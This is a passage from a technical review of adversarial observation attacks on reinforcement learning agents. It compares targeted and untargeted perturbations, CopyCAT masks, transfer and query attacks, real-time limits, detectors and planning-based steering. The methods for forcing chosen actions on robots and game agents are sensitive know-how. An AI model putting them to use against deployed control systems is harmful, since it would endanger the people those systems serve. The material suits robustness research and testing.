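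| Environment | No attack | AdapAM | Noise on all agents | Control of one fixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft 1c3s5z | 100% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| StarCraft 8m | 100% | 0% | 6% | 25% |
| StarCraft bane_vs_bane | 100% | 22% | 16% | 36% |
| StarCraft 27m_vs_30m | 94% | 28% | 23% | 39% |
| Football counterattack | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Football 3_vs_1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 16% |

The attack clearly harms the teams, but Chen and colleagues do not report how often the attacked agent took the chosen action. A team can also lose because the perturbation made the agent take a different action. They cite a 100% success rate for the Carlini-Wagner method, but that rate can only hold for the network on which the attacker computes the perturbation. Here that network is a surrogate, and a perturbation that works on it may fail on the real agent.

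The comparisons with other methods are inconclusive. Direct control makes an agent take the attacker's action every time, yet it did less damage than AdapAM. AdapAM's advantage therefore probably comes from choosing a different agent as the game develops, or from choosing worse actions, rather than from forcing actions more reliably. Random noise did about as much damage as AdapAM, and more in the two largest battles, but it affected every agent and was two to three times as large. Its largest change to any value averaged 0.31 to 0.40 across the environments, compared with 0.10 to 0.19 for AdapAM. A better control would have been noise of the same size as AdapAM's changes, applied only to the agents AdapAM selected.

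AdapAM was harder to detect than random noise. A detector that looks for abnormal actions had an F1 score between 0.36 and 0.71 against AdapAM and between 0.82 and 0.92 against random noise. The F1 score accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and a score of 1 would be perfect detection.

Chen and colleagues also attacked teams trained to resist attacks. In the two largest battles, these teams won 24% and 29% of games under AdapAM but 21% and 25% under random noise, which contradicts the paper's claim that AdapAM had a stronger effect than the other methods "in all cases".

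### How failure shows

A tester can detect one kind of failure by checking the loss, which is high when the victim's action is still far from the target's. Yamabe and colleagues found that the loss remained high at several points along an episode even after all 30 PGD steps, which fits the attack's poor results over whole episodes.

A high final loss can mean that no suitable observation exists within the budget or that the search missed it. Yamabe and colleagues raised the budget from 0.3 to up to 10 standard deviations. The attack improved on most tasks, probably because a larger budget contains more observations that produce the target action, but it did not improve when the target was opening a drawer. A suitable observation may still have existed in that case, because the step size grew with the budget. At the largest budget, a single step was a third of a standard deviation, which is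 more than the entire original budget. Steps that large can easily jump over a small region that works.

A tester can separate the two explanations by repeating the search from several random starting points and with several step sizes. If the final losses differ widely, the search is the cause. If they are all similarly high, the budget is the more likely cause, but proving it requires a mathematical bound on the victim's output, like the one worked out above for the three-action victim.

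A perturbation can also arrive too late. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) count an attack as too slow if it takes longer than the average time between two observations, which is about 16.7 milliseconds at 60 frames a second. They measured about 1.8 milliseconds for earlier attacks, which is fast enough, and 0.027 milliseconds for adding a perturbation computed in advance. If each PGD step took 1.8 milliseconds, 30 steps would take 54 milliseconds, or more than three frames. Xiao and colleagues rate FGSM as fast enough for real time, and both the Carlini-Wagner method and finite differences as too slow. Even 1,200 queries would fit in 16.7 milliseconds only if each took no more than about 14 microseconds.

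The time available may be even shorter, because the attacker has to alter each picture after the camera produces it and before the agent reads it. An agent that stores several frames may already have saved the clean one. A late perturbation may still confuse the victim, but delay harms a targeted attack more than an untargeted one, because the attacker computed the perturbation for an earlier observation and the target policy may now call for a different action.

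Simulations can hide this problem because the game normally waits while the attacker computes. For example, one attack that Xiao and colleagues list as real-time computes a single perturbation from the first frames of an episode and adds it to all later frames. Tekgul and Marchal object that the attacker has to freeze the game to compute it. A tester should therefore measure the time per step on realistic hardware and count any perturbation that misses its frame as a failure.

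## Why a chosen action is harder to force than a wrong one

Forcing a chosen action may take a larger perturbation, a longer search or better knowledge of the victim than causing just any wrong action. Sometimes no perturbation can force the chosen action.

### One region out of several

Suppose the victim picks from a list of K actions and normally takes action a₀ on the current observation. Each of the other K − 1 actions has its own region, the set of perturbations that make the victim take that action. An untargeted attack succeeds anywhere in the union of these regions, while a targeted attack has to reach one particular region. If ε_a is the smallest budget that forces action a, then the smallest budget that causes a wrong action is

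ε_wrong = min ε_a, over all actions a other than a₀.

Forcing a chosen action other than a₀ never takes a smaller budget than causing a wrong one. It can take the same budget, because the attacker may want the action that is easiest to force. An agent with two actions has only one wrong action, so for that agent the two attacks are identical. A targeted attack is easier at steps where the target policy also picks a₀, because the attacker can leave the observation unchanged, while an attacker who wants a wrong action at every step has to change it.

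The three-action victim from the previous section shows how far the budgets can differ. It reads two numbers, both 0, and its logits are 2.0 + o₁ for left, 1.8 + o₂ for stay and 0.5 − o₁ − o₂ for right. To make action a overtake left, the attacker has to close the gap between their logits. If each reading changes by at most ε, the gap shrinks by at most ε times the L1 norm of the difference between the two actions' weights, which is the sum of the sizes of its entries. The attacker therefore needs slightly more than

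ε = (Z(left) − Z(a)) / ‖w_a − w_left‖₁.

| Action | Logit gap to left | Weights minus left's weights | L1 norm | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.2 | (−1, 1) | 2 | just over 0.1 |
| Right | 1.5 | (−2, −1) | 3 | just over 0.5 |

An attacker needs a budget of just over 0.1 to force some wrong action, but five times as much to force "right". "Right" must overtake "stay" as well as the agent's original choice, and overtaking "stay" takes 1.3/3, or about 0.43. Lowering both readings helps "right" against both actions, so a budget just over 0.5 is enough.

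With other weights, the attacker may be unable to raise the target action's logit above both of the others at once. For example, suppose a victim has a single reading o and logits o for left, −o for right and −0.1 for stay. At o = 0.05 it goes left, and lowering the reading by just over 0.05 makes it go right. "Stay" has a higher logit than "left" only if o is below −0.1, and a higher logit than "right" only if o is above 0.1. No reading meets both conditions, so the attacker can't make this victim stay with any budget.

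If the victim samples its actions, the comparison is between the probability that it takes the chosen action and the probability that it takes any wrong action. In the earlier example, lowering both readings by 0.6 makes the three-action victim go right with probability 0.43, but it takes some action other than left with probability 0.68.

A tester should also check whether different actions have different effects. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, attacked a Pong agent with six actions. By trying each action, they found only three effects: the paddle moves up, moves down or does nothing. An untargeted attack that swaps one "up" action for the other counts as a success even though the paddle moves as before. A targeted attack that aims for one "up" action and gets the other counts as a failure even though the paddle moves as the attacker intended.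 Grouping actions by effect corrects both errors.

### Exact search

An attacker who can force a chosen action can also force a wrong one by searching for a perturbation that produces each of the K − 1 other actions and keeping the smallest. For an Atari agent with 18 actions, this takes 17 searches. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of doing the same thing.

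The targeted problem can also be converted into an untargeted one. An attacker who has the weights can build a network with two outputs, the target action's logit and the highest logit among the other actions. Changing which output is larger is the same as making the original victim take the target action. So when the victim picks from a list of actions, the targeted problem is not in a harder complexity class than the untargeted one.

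Forcing a chosen action and forcing any wrong one are both hard problems to solve exactly. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered networks built from ReLUs, units that output max(0, x), and proved that deciding whether any input satisfies a given set of linear limits on such a network's inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed input quickly by running the network, but no known method quickly finds an input that satisfies the limits in every case where one exists.

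Their proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of n clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the solver has to set each variable to 1 (true) or 0 (false) so that every clause holds. The network takes the variables as inputs and computes "not z" as 1 − z. For each clause it computes

1 − max(0, 1 − the sum of the clause's three terms),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. These values add up to n only if the puzzle is solved. Extra ReLUs keep each input close to 0 or 1.

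Both kinds of attack fit this form, with the budget limiting the inputs. A targeted attack requires K − 1 inequalities to hold together, Z(a*) ≥ Z(a) for every other action a, while an untargeted attack splits into K − 1 separate problems with one inequality each. But the proof constrains several outputs at once, so it does not directly show that a problem involving a single pair of actions is hard.

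A small change to the construction does show this. The victim now has two actions, and its inputs start at 0.5 with a budget of 0.5, so each can take any value from 0 to 1. The logit for "left" is n − 0.5. The logit for "right" is the sum of the clause values minus 3n times the total distance of the inputs from their nearest whole numbers. ReLUs can compute the distance for each input x as x − max(0, 2x − 1). The penalty is large enough that moving an input to its nearest whole number never lowers the logit for "right". The victim can therefore choose "right" only if some setting of zeros and ones satisfies all n clauses. Forcing "right" is as hard as solving the puzzle, and so is causing a wrong action, because the victim has only two actions.

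For small networks, it is still possible to check exactly whether a perturbation can change the chosen action. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, and chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. For one network, they checked whether any perturbation within a given L∞ limit could change the advisory at each of five chosen inputs. At one input, they ruled this out in 6 seconds for a limit of 0.01 and in about four hours for 0.1. At another, they found a perturbation within 0.1 in about two minutes.

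These tests were untargeted, but the researchers also proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" for any input in a specified region where the intruder is directly ahead. An attacker whose false readings stay within that region therefore cannot force that advisory. The proofs have a small gap, because the software uses floating-point arithmetic and cannot completely exclude rounding errors.

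An Atari agent's network is much larger, with thousands of ReLUs. In the worst case, an exact search has to consider both states of every ReLU, active and inactive, so each additional ReLU can double the work. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on Katz and colleagues' method to verify convolutional networks, the type Atari agents usually have.

### Size of the perturbation and length of the search

Carlini and Wagner measured how much the choice of target matters on images of handwritten digits, which have ten labels. They attacked each image towards a random wrong label and also recorded the easiest and hardest wrong labels. The easiest gives the distance an ideal untargeted attack would need. They also compared search objectives, including the logit gap f from the previous section and the same gap computed from probabilities.

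| Target label | Average L2 change, logit objective | Success, logit objective | Success, probability objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.94 | 100% | 80% |
| Random | 3.47 | 100% | 44% |
| Hardest | 6.03 | 100% | 18% |

A random target needed a change 1.8 times as large as the easiest target, and the hardest needed one 3.1 times as large. The last column shows that a poor search method makes targeted attacks look even harder than they are. The logit objective always found a suitable perturbation, but the probability objective missed most of those for the hardest targets. When a network is confident, its probabilities barely respond to small input changes, so the search has almost no gradient to follow. A tester using such an objective could wrongly conclude that a victim resists targeted attacks.

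This experiment compares perturbation sizes but not running times, since each attack ran 10,000 gradient steps for each of 20 values of the constant c, whatever the target. About 1,000 steps were usually enough to get within 5% of the best result.

The number of steps matters more in another study. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) attacked five image classifiers with 1,000 labels each, using 100 images and target labels unrelated to what the images showed. A single step along the gradient made the attacked classifier mislabel 95 to 99% of the images, but a single step aimed at a chosen label failed on most images, whatever its size. A search of 100 steps reached the chosen label every time.

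They argue that this is because a single gradient gives only one line to search along, and that line passes through few labels. For one image, they mapped the labels on a plane containing the gradient and a random direction, and found at most 21 of the 1,000 labels. An agent with three distinct actions has far fewer regions that the line could miss, so a single step should work better against it than against these classifiers.

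Kos and Song drew similar maps for one Pong frame. Small changes moved their agent back and forth between several actions, even after they grouped the actions by effect. This would help a targeted attacker, at least on that frame. But they ran only untargeted attacks, as did Korkmaz, so neither study shows how large a perturbation it would have taken to force a chosen action.

### Transfer and queries

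The largest measured difference arises when attackers lack the victim's weights and compute perturbations on another network. Liu and colleagues tested how often perturbations computed on one or more classifiers worked on a classifier that was not used to compute them.

| Perturbation computed on | Any wrong label | The chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 61–95% | 0–4% |
| Four classifiers together | 94–100% | 11–46% |

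In the first row, the perturbations had a root-mean-square change of about 23 grey levels for both targeted and untargeted attacks. In the second row, the untargeted perturbations averaged about 17 grey levels and the targeted ones about 30, so the targeted attacks did worse despite making larger changes.

The researchers also sent some of the targeted images to a commercial image-recognition service with its own set of labels. Of the images computed on four classifiers, 76% received labels unrelated to their true content, but only 18% received a label close to the target. For images computed on one classifier, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged by eye whether labels were close, but the comparison is still useful because both rates come from the same images.

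The maps of labels suggest why a chosen label is harder to force than a wrong one. The boundary around the correct label lay in roughly the same place for all five classifiers, so an image that crossed it for one classifier usually crossed it for the others. Further from the original image, the classifiers differed in which wrong label came next. Computing one perturbation for several classifiers favours regions where they all give the same label.

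These measurements were made on classifiers published in 2014 and 2015, and targeted transfer has improved since then. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) achieved it between classifiers with no labels in common by aiming at related labels on the classifier they could inspect. The gap should also be narrower for agents with few actions. A random error by a Pong agent has a one-in-two chance of producing the effect the attacker wanted, compared with one in 999 for a classifier with 1,000 labels.

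Hussenot and colleagues expect targeted attacks to be hard to transfer between agents, because training the same algorithm twice can produce policies with very different boundaries between actions. They cite Kos and Song for evidence that targeted attacks transfer poorly, but Kos and Song did not test transfer. The description matches the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

An attacker can avoid relying on transfer by querying the victim. With the finite-difference method of Xiao and colleagues, estimating each gradient takes the same number of queries for targeted and untargeted attacks, so a targeted attack needs more queries only if it takes more gradient steps. The difference can be larger if the attacker sees only the victim's actions. An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as a query returns a different action, but a targeted attacker may see several other actions before the chosen one,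 or never see it. Inkawhich and colleagues found that starting from a transferred perturbation greatly reduced the number of queries and raised the success rate.

### Actions that are real numbers

Almost any perturbation changes a robot's action slightly, so both kinds of attack need a tolerance. Suppose an action has d components, each between −1 and 1, and matches the target if every component is within 0.1 of the target's. Each component must then fall in an interval 0.2 wide out of a range of 2, so if the target is not too close to the edge, the matching actions fill 0.1^d of the total volume. This is one part in 10,000 for four components, and one in a million for HalfCheetah, which has six. With the same tolerance, an action is wrong if at least one component differs from the victim's normal action by more than 0.1, and such actions fill nearly all of the volume.

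Volume is only a rough guide to difficulty, because the attacker does not draw actions at random. A gradient search moves all the action's components towards the target at once. The budget also limits which actions the victim can produce. A large share of these reachable actions may match a target close to the victim's normal action, but none will match a target that is too far away.

Controllers often clip their outputs, which makes extreme actions easier to force than their small share of the action space suggests. If the upper limit is 1, every larger output becomes exactly 1, so an attacker who wants full force only has to push the output to 1 or higher. Dependencies between action components can make other actions harder or impossible to force. If two torques both rise with the same sensor reading and depend on nothing else, no perturbation can raise one and lower the other.

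If the controller is a ReLU network, exact search for a target action is in the same complexity class as exact search for a wrong one. To find a wrong action, the attacker can run 2d separate searches, one for moving each of the action's d components up by more than 0.1 and one for moving it down by more than 0.1. Only one of these has to succeed, whereas matching a target takes a single search in which 2d inequalities hold at once.

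### From one step to an episode

Small differences in success at each step can become large over an episode. Suppose an attack has an 85% chance of forcing the chosen action at each step, independently of the other steps. Its chance of succeeding 20 times in a row is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. At 99% per step, that chance is about 82%. For a 50% chance of succeeding at every step, the attack needs a success rate of about 96.6% per step over 20 steps and 99.93% over 1,000.

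However, successive steps are not independent. Consecutive observations look alike, so an attacker who cannot force an action at one step probably cannot force it at the next. When failures cluster in this way, the stretches without errors are longer. For example, if an attack succeeds at 85% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode and all 150 failures fall in one block, about 83% of the possible 20-step stretches contain no failure. The all-or-nothing episodes that Yamabe and colleagues saw at small budgets fit this pattern.

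Dependence between steps can also make an attack less successful. If the attacker fails to force one action, the victim can end up in a state where the target policy's actions are useless. The whole behaviour is then more likely to fail, even if the attacker forces every later action.

Many steps hardly affect the outcome. When the ball in Pong is moving away, for instance, the paddle has time to recover from a wrong move. Kos and Song perturbed a frame only if the agent's value estimate was above 1.4, which suggested that the agent was about to score. This took about 120 perturbations per episode and was very effective, whereas perturbing every tenth frame took about 125 and did little harm.

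The steps that matter to a targeted attacker are those where the target behaviour depends on an action the victim would not normally take. If only 4 of the 20 steps matter, an attack that works 85% of the time has a 52% chance of succeeding at all four, again assuming independence. Later corrections can also make up for errors, as they did for the human operators in Yin and colleagues' experiments.

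Kos and Song found that computing a new perturbation only every tenth frame, and reusing it on the frames in between, worked as well as computing one for every frame. An untargeted attacker can reuse a perturbation for as long as it still disrupts the victim, but a targeted attacker has to switch perturbations whenever the target policy's action changes.

Minimising reward over a whole episode is difficult too. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) defines the optimal attack as the one that gives the victim the lowest expected return. Finding it requires planning, because a wrong move may not cause a loss until much later. Xiao and colleagues compare training a network to carry out such an attack with training a policy. Because attackers generally cannot use the training environment, Wang proposes a greedy attack that does not interact with it. In Atari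 games, this attack lowered the victim's return more than existing attacks did.

If the target policy already exists, a behaviour-targeted attack can be easier to learn than a reward-minimisation attack, because the attacker gets feedback at every step. The attacker can compute the target action and measure how likely the victim is to take it, so an episode of 1,000 steps provides 1,000 learning signals. An attacker who minimises reward may see a single penalty at the end and then has to work out which perturbations caused it. Qiaoben and colleagues used feedback at every step to minimise reward, by giving the victim a losing policy to imitate.

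The signal is less useful when the attacker cannot make the victim take the target action. It shows that the victim is not following the target policy, but not which of the actions the attacker can induce would lead back to the target behaviour, so the attacker again has to plan ahead. An attacker who only wants to reduce reward can choose another harmful behaviour that is easier to cause, but one who wants a robot arm to open a drawer has to cause that specific behaviour.

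## Perturbations computed in advance: CopyCAT

The gradient attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every observation. In CopyCAT, which Hussenot and colleagues presented at the AAMAS conference in 2020, the attacker computes one fixed perturbation, or mask, for each of the victim's possible actions before the episode starts. At each step, the attacker finds out which action the target policy would take and adds the mask for that action to the newest frame. For an Atari game with 18 actions, the masks together contain about 127,000 numbers, which fit in half a megabyte.

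A universal perturbation is one that works on many different inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced them for image classifiers in 2017, aiming to cause any wrong label. Each CopyCAT mask, however, has to make the agent choose one particular action, whatever is on the screen.

### Computing and using the masks

The three-action victim from the earlier examples shows how one mask can work on many observations. Its logits are 2.0 + o₁ for left, 1.8 + o₂ for stay and 0.5 − o₁ − o₂ for right. A mask that lowers both readings by 0.6 raises the logit for right by 1.2 and lowers the other two by 0.6 each, so right gains 1.8 on both of them whatever the readings were. The victim then goes right on every observation where right had trailed the best action by less than 1.8. In a neural network the gain differs from one observation to the next, so the attacker has to search for a mask that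 raises the target action enough on nearly all of them.

To do this, the attacker first watches the victim play normally and records 10,000 observations. This is about 11 minutes of play if the victim acts on every fourth frame. For each action a, the attacker then looks for the mask δ_a that solves this problem:

maximise the average of log π(a | f(o_t + δ_a, earlier frames)) − α‖δ_a‖₂ over the recorded observations, with no entry of δ_a larger than ε in size.

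Here f is the step that stacks the newest frame with the three before it. The gradient has to pass through both f and the victim's network, so f has to be differentiable and the attacker needs the network's weights. In each update, the attacker takes a gradient step on eight observations with the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each pixel, and then clips any entry that exceeds ε. One pass through the 10,000 observations takes 1,250 updates.

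The 2020 text has a plus sign in front of α, which must be a mistake. A plus sign would reward larger masks, but Hussenot and colleagues describe the term as a way of making masks smaller and harder to detect. Their success rates also rise as α falls, which makes sense only if α limits the mask's size. In the first version of the paper, *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) minimise −log π + α‖δ‖₂², which is equivalent to maximising log π − α‖δ‖₂².

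The first version squares the norm, but the 2020 version does not. The effect of a given α depends on this choice and on the brightness scale. One published mask has an L2 norm of 0.78 and α = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the term as printed is about 0.00001, which is too small to matter next to the log-probability unless the victim is already almost certain to take the chosen action. With the norm squared and measured in grey levels, the term is about 0.5. Anyone reimplementing the attack should therefore tune α from scratch.

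The objective averages the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. Schott and colleagues describe CopyCAT as maximising the average probability itself, which can favour a different mask. Suppose one mask gives the action a probability of 0.5 on each of two observations, while another gives it 0.98 on the first and 0.1 on the second. The second mask has the higher average probability (0.54 compared with 0.5), but the first has the higher average logarithm (−0.69 compared with −1.16). With the logarithm, the search avoids masks that give the action a very low probability on some observations.

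During the attack, the attacker feeds the true observations to the target policy to get an action. The attacker then adds the mask for that action to the newest frame, clips the result to the valid brightness range and passes it to the victim. The same set of masks can be used with any target policy, because they are computed without it.

Attack conditions differ in two ways from the conditions under which the masks are computed. The recorded frames are clean, but during an attack the three older frames carry earlier masks. A successful attack also takes the victim to screens it would not normally reach. In the first version, Hussenot and colleagues addressed the first difference by adding random noise of up to 50 grey levels to the older frames while computing the masks, and the second by recording 25 episodes played by the target policy as well as 25 played by the victim. The 2020 objective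 includes neither measure, and the results suggest that these Atari games did not require them.

### Results in Atari games

Hussenot and colleagues attacked DQN agents in Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid, trying to make them follow the policy of a Rainbow agent. They averaged each result over five separately trained DQN agents, with 80 episodes each, but used only one Rainbow agent. The emulator sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, which made the games partly random. For comparison, they ran targeted FGSM with the same Rainbow policy as the target and, as with CopyCAT, changed only the newest frame.

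| | CopyCAT | Targeted FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | Many, before the episode | One at each time step |
| Best action-match rate | Over 99% | About 75% in Space Invaders |
| Average return reached Rainbow's | In all three games | In none |

CopyCAT reproduced Rainbow's return consistently when ε was at least 0.04, about 10 grey levels, and α was below 10⁻⁶. The published graphs show how much the match rate varied but not how much the return did. Hussenot and colleagues explain that Rainbow's own scores vary widely, so a perfect copy's scores would too. This is reasonable, but readers still have no measure of how close the two averages were.

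FGSM did worse because it takes only one gradient step, while CopyCAT takes thousands, so the comparison does not show that fixed masks are better than fresh perturbations. An attacker who searches afresh at each step can also use any mask within the budget, so a thorough search can always do at least as well. The first version of the paper includes the missing comparison, with attacks that take several gradient steps on each frame. In Space Invaders, these attacks brought DQN almost to Rainbow's return with a limit of about 1.5 grey levels, while FGSM again fell short. The fixed masks needed a limit roughly seven times as large, although for some of the per-frame attacks the limit applied to the root-mean-square change instead of the largest one.

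CopyCAT's masks can have a small L2 norm even when the L∞ limit is large. With ε = 0.03, FGSM's perturbation has an L2 norm of 84 × 0.03 = 2.52. The mask mentioned above that makes the victim do nothing in Space Invaders has the same limit but a norm of 0.78, equivalent to changing only 676 pixels by the full 0.03. But this mask comes from a run with a lower ε and a higher α than the settings that consistently reproduced Rainbow's return, so the masks from those settings probably had larger norms.

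The masks in the first version had no L∞ limit. One changed some pixels by 75 grey levels, though it left most of the picture almost untouched. Hussenot and colleagues judged that a person could play just as well with such a mask on the screen, but did not test this.

### Matching actions and matching behaviour

In one setting, CopyCAT made the victim take the target's action 85% of the time, yet the victim's return never reached Rainbow's. Hussenot and colleagues suggest that the victim's behaviour matches the target's only when the share of matching actions exceeds some minimum. This is consistent with their earlier per-frame attacks, where the best returns came from episodes in which more than 95% of actions matched. *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, a workshop paper on Space Invaders by Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, also reports this result.

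The paper gives the budget for the 85% figure as ε = 5, which cannot be on the same scale as its other budgets of around 0.03 to 0.05. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a limit of 5 allows any change. The 5 may mean grey levels out of 255, the unit used in the paper's first version. That is about 0.02, which would fit the other results. The 5 is probably not a misprint for 0.05, because budgets of 0.04 and above reproduced Rainbow's return when α was small enough. The paper does not make the intended value clear, so the 85% cannot be quoted as the result for a particular budget.

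A match rate of 85% may not be enough, partly because errors compound over an episode. With masks, the errors may also all involve the same action. Suppose the target policy fires at 15% of the steps, and the mask for firing never works while all the other masks always do. The match rate is 85%, but the victim never fires, so it would score nothing in Space Invaders. Hussenot and colleagues report only the overall rate. A tester should report the rate for each action, which also shows which masks need more work.

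### Hidden weights, untrained victims and photographs

For an attacker without the victim's network weights, Hussenot and colleagues computed masks on four proxies, which were other DQN agents trained with the victim's algorithm. At each update, they averaged the proxies' action probabilities using four random weights that add up to 1. In half of all such draws, one proxy has more than half of the total weight, so a mask that works on the plain average of the four but fails on one of them is likely to do badly.

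They computed 100 masks for each action in this way, differing only in the random seed. They then tried all the masks on the victim, with randomly chosen masks on the three older frames, and kept the one for each action that most often made the victim choose it. The attack worked in Air Raid, the only game for which they give results, but less well than with masks computed from the victim's weights. They call these results preliminary. They do not report how well the masks worked before selection, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the proxies and how much from querying the victim.

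Hussenot and colleagues drew two conclusions from their tests on untrained victims that seem to conflict. FGSM did at least as well as CopyCAT on networks with random weights, so in 2020 they concluded that untrained networks are easier to fool. In the first version of the paper, they had described the same task as harder. Per-frame attacks needed a limit of 5 grey levels in Space Invaders and 10 in HERO to raise an untrained victim to Rainbow's return, but about 1.5 to bring a trained victim close to it.

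Both findings can be true. If an untrained network's outputs change steadily as its input changes, one gradient step finds nearly as good a perturbation as a long search. If they also change slowly, the perturbation still has to be large. "Easier to fool" would then mean that a simpler method is enough, and a tester should not assume that a smaller budget is too.

Hussenot and colleagues also tested whether masks work on realistic images, using VGG16, an image classifier with 1,000 labels. They computed one mask from 80 photographs to make the classifier output the label "tiger shark". The mask produced this label on 90% of those photographs and on 88.44% of new ones. The small difference shows that a mask can work on new images even when the attacker has few examples. But they tried only one label and do not state the budget for this test. The test also did not measure whether a mask can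 control a sequence of decisions.

### Limits of one mask per action

CopyCAT requires a finite list of actions. For a robot with six joints, three levels of torque per joint would require 3⁶ = 729 masks, and ten levels would require a million. An attacker could instead aim each mask at an interval for one component of the action, the kind of target that *SEBA* uses. To control all six joints, the attacker would have to add six masks together. The masks would share one budget, and each could disturb the joints that the others control.

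A mask also has to work on the observations where its action is hardest to force, even if these are rare. In the three-action example, a mask of 0.6 on each reading is enough wherever "right" trails by less than 1.8, but an observation where it trails by 2.5 requires more than 0.83. An attacker who computes a new perturbation for each observation can use the larger change only where it is necessary.

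Bai and colleagues criticise CopyCAT and other earlier targeted attacks as rigid and inefficient because they rely on predefined targets. This is only partly fair to CopyCAT. An attacker can change the target policy without recomputing any masks, but still has to supply a policy that works on every screen the victim reaches. A person could also choose the masks during play, much as the operators in Yin and colleagues' experiments chose among perturbations for different directions.

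The victim and target had learned the same game, so the attack probably led to screens similar to those recorded beforehand. The experiments therefore don't show how well masks work when the target's behaviour leads the victim to quite different screens. HERO is a slightly better test of this, because its surroundings change as the game goes on and a better player probably sees more of them. A target policy that made the player hide in a corner would be a stronger test.

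### Universal perturbations and real-time cost after CopyCAT

Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues studied universal perturbations meant to cause a wrong action, no matter which one. Their attack most like CopyCAT, UAP-O, adds the same perturbation to every frame. The attacker records one episode and keeps the observations where the victim's Q-values differ most between actions, since the choice of action probably matters most there. The attacker goes through these observations repeatedly, and whenever the perturbation leaves the victim's action unchanged, adds the smallest change that alters it and cuts the result back to the budget. The search stops when the perturbation changes the victim's action on 95% of these observations.

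With ε = 0.01, this attack lowered a DQN agent's average score from 21 to −19.8 in Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, and from 34 to 4 in Freeway. CopyCAT needed a limit at least four times as large to reproduce Rainbow's return. The games and agents differed, so this is weak evidence that targeted masks need larger changes.

Hussenot and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on DQN in Space Invaders in their early experiments, which allows a closer comparison. According to the workshop paper, a constant untargeted perturbation with an ε of around 2 grey levels reduced the agent to the level of random play. This corresponds to an L2 norm of about 168. The targeted mask that changed some pixels by 75 grey levels had an L2 norm of 353, about twice as large, though a smaller mask might also have worked.

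Fixed perturbations take very little time to apply. In Pong with a DQN victim, Tekgul and colleagues needed 138 seconds to compute UAP-O's perturbation in advance and then 0.027 milliseconds per frame to add it. FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds per frame, which is also fast enough for real time, so the time saved matters mainly when the alternative is a longer search such as PGD.

CopyCAT must take longer than 0.027 milliseconds, because the attacker has to run the target policy on every frame. Schott and colleagues leave out this step when they list CopyCAT as needing no computation during the attack. Hussenot and colleagues do not report timings. If the target network is about the same size as the victim's, one forward pass should take less time than FGSM, which also has to compute a gradient.

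Masks should also tolerate delay better than perturbations computed for a single frame, because the mask for "left" works on most frames. If it arrives one frame late, it still works as long as the target policy still chooses left.

Later work also uses universal perturbations. *FLARE* (2023) uses universal masks to fingerprint trained agents. *CIVA* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that plan with a learned model of what they see, includes a single perturbation for all frames as a baseline. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) and *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) compute fixed perturbations for robot policies that see through cameras, and the second paper includes a steering mode.

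Fixed perturbations can also defeat defences that stop perturbations computed anew for each frame. Tekgul and colleagues tested visual foresight, a defence that predicts the newest frame from earlier frames and actions. If the predicted and observed frames give very different Q-values, the agent acts on the predicted one. In Pong with ε = 0.01, this defence kept the average score at 21 under FGSM, but the score fell to 0.4 under UAP-O, possibly because a constant perturbation also affects the earlier frames used for the prediction.

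AD³, the detector that Tekgul and colleagues designed, monitors the agent's actions and not the images. It records how often each action follows another in normal play, and raises an alarm if these frequencies change too much for too long. In Pong it detected all five attacks they tried, with no false alarms. It did less well in Breakout, where an attacked agent often lost before it had taken enough actions for the detector to work.

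They did not test AD³ on targeted attacks. It might detect a victim steered by CopyCAT, because the victim's sequence of actions would follow the target policy's patterns instead of its own. The detector would have little evidence of an attack if the two policies produced similar action sequences, or if the attacker added masks at only a few steps.

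## Planning perturbations over a whole episode

The attacks described so far treat each step as a separate problem, starting from the action the attacker wants at that step. This can fail when the attacker cannot force one of the actions. Suppose a delivery robot can reach the attacker's building by two routes, and the shorter one begins with a left turn that no observation within the budget produces. An attacker who keeps aiming for the left turn never gets the robot there, even if every turn on the longer route is easy to force. To choose the longer route, the attacker has to look several steps ahead and know which actions the attack can cause.

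### Planning actions, then forcing them

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed what they believed was the first attack on a deep reinforcement learning agent that plans ahead. In this "enchanting" attack, the attacker chooses a target state, given as a picture of the game screen, and tries to bring the agent there in H steps. At each step, the attacker:

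1. samples 2,000 sequences of H actions;
2. uses a video prediction model to predict the screen at the end of each sequence;
3. keeps the 400 sequences whose predicted screens are closest to the target, and samples again with those actions favoured;
4. after the last round of sampling, takes the best sequence and forces its first action with the Carlini-Wagner method;
5. observes the real new screen and plans again from there.

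Planning again at every step lets the attacker recover when the victim takes a different action than planned, but it takes a lot of computation. Lin and colleagues appear to have used five rounds of sampling, which means 10,000 candidate sequences for every action the victim takes. The attacker can train the prediction model on recordings of the game without any information about the victim, but needs the victim's weights to use the Carlini-Wagner method.

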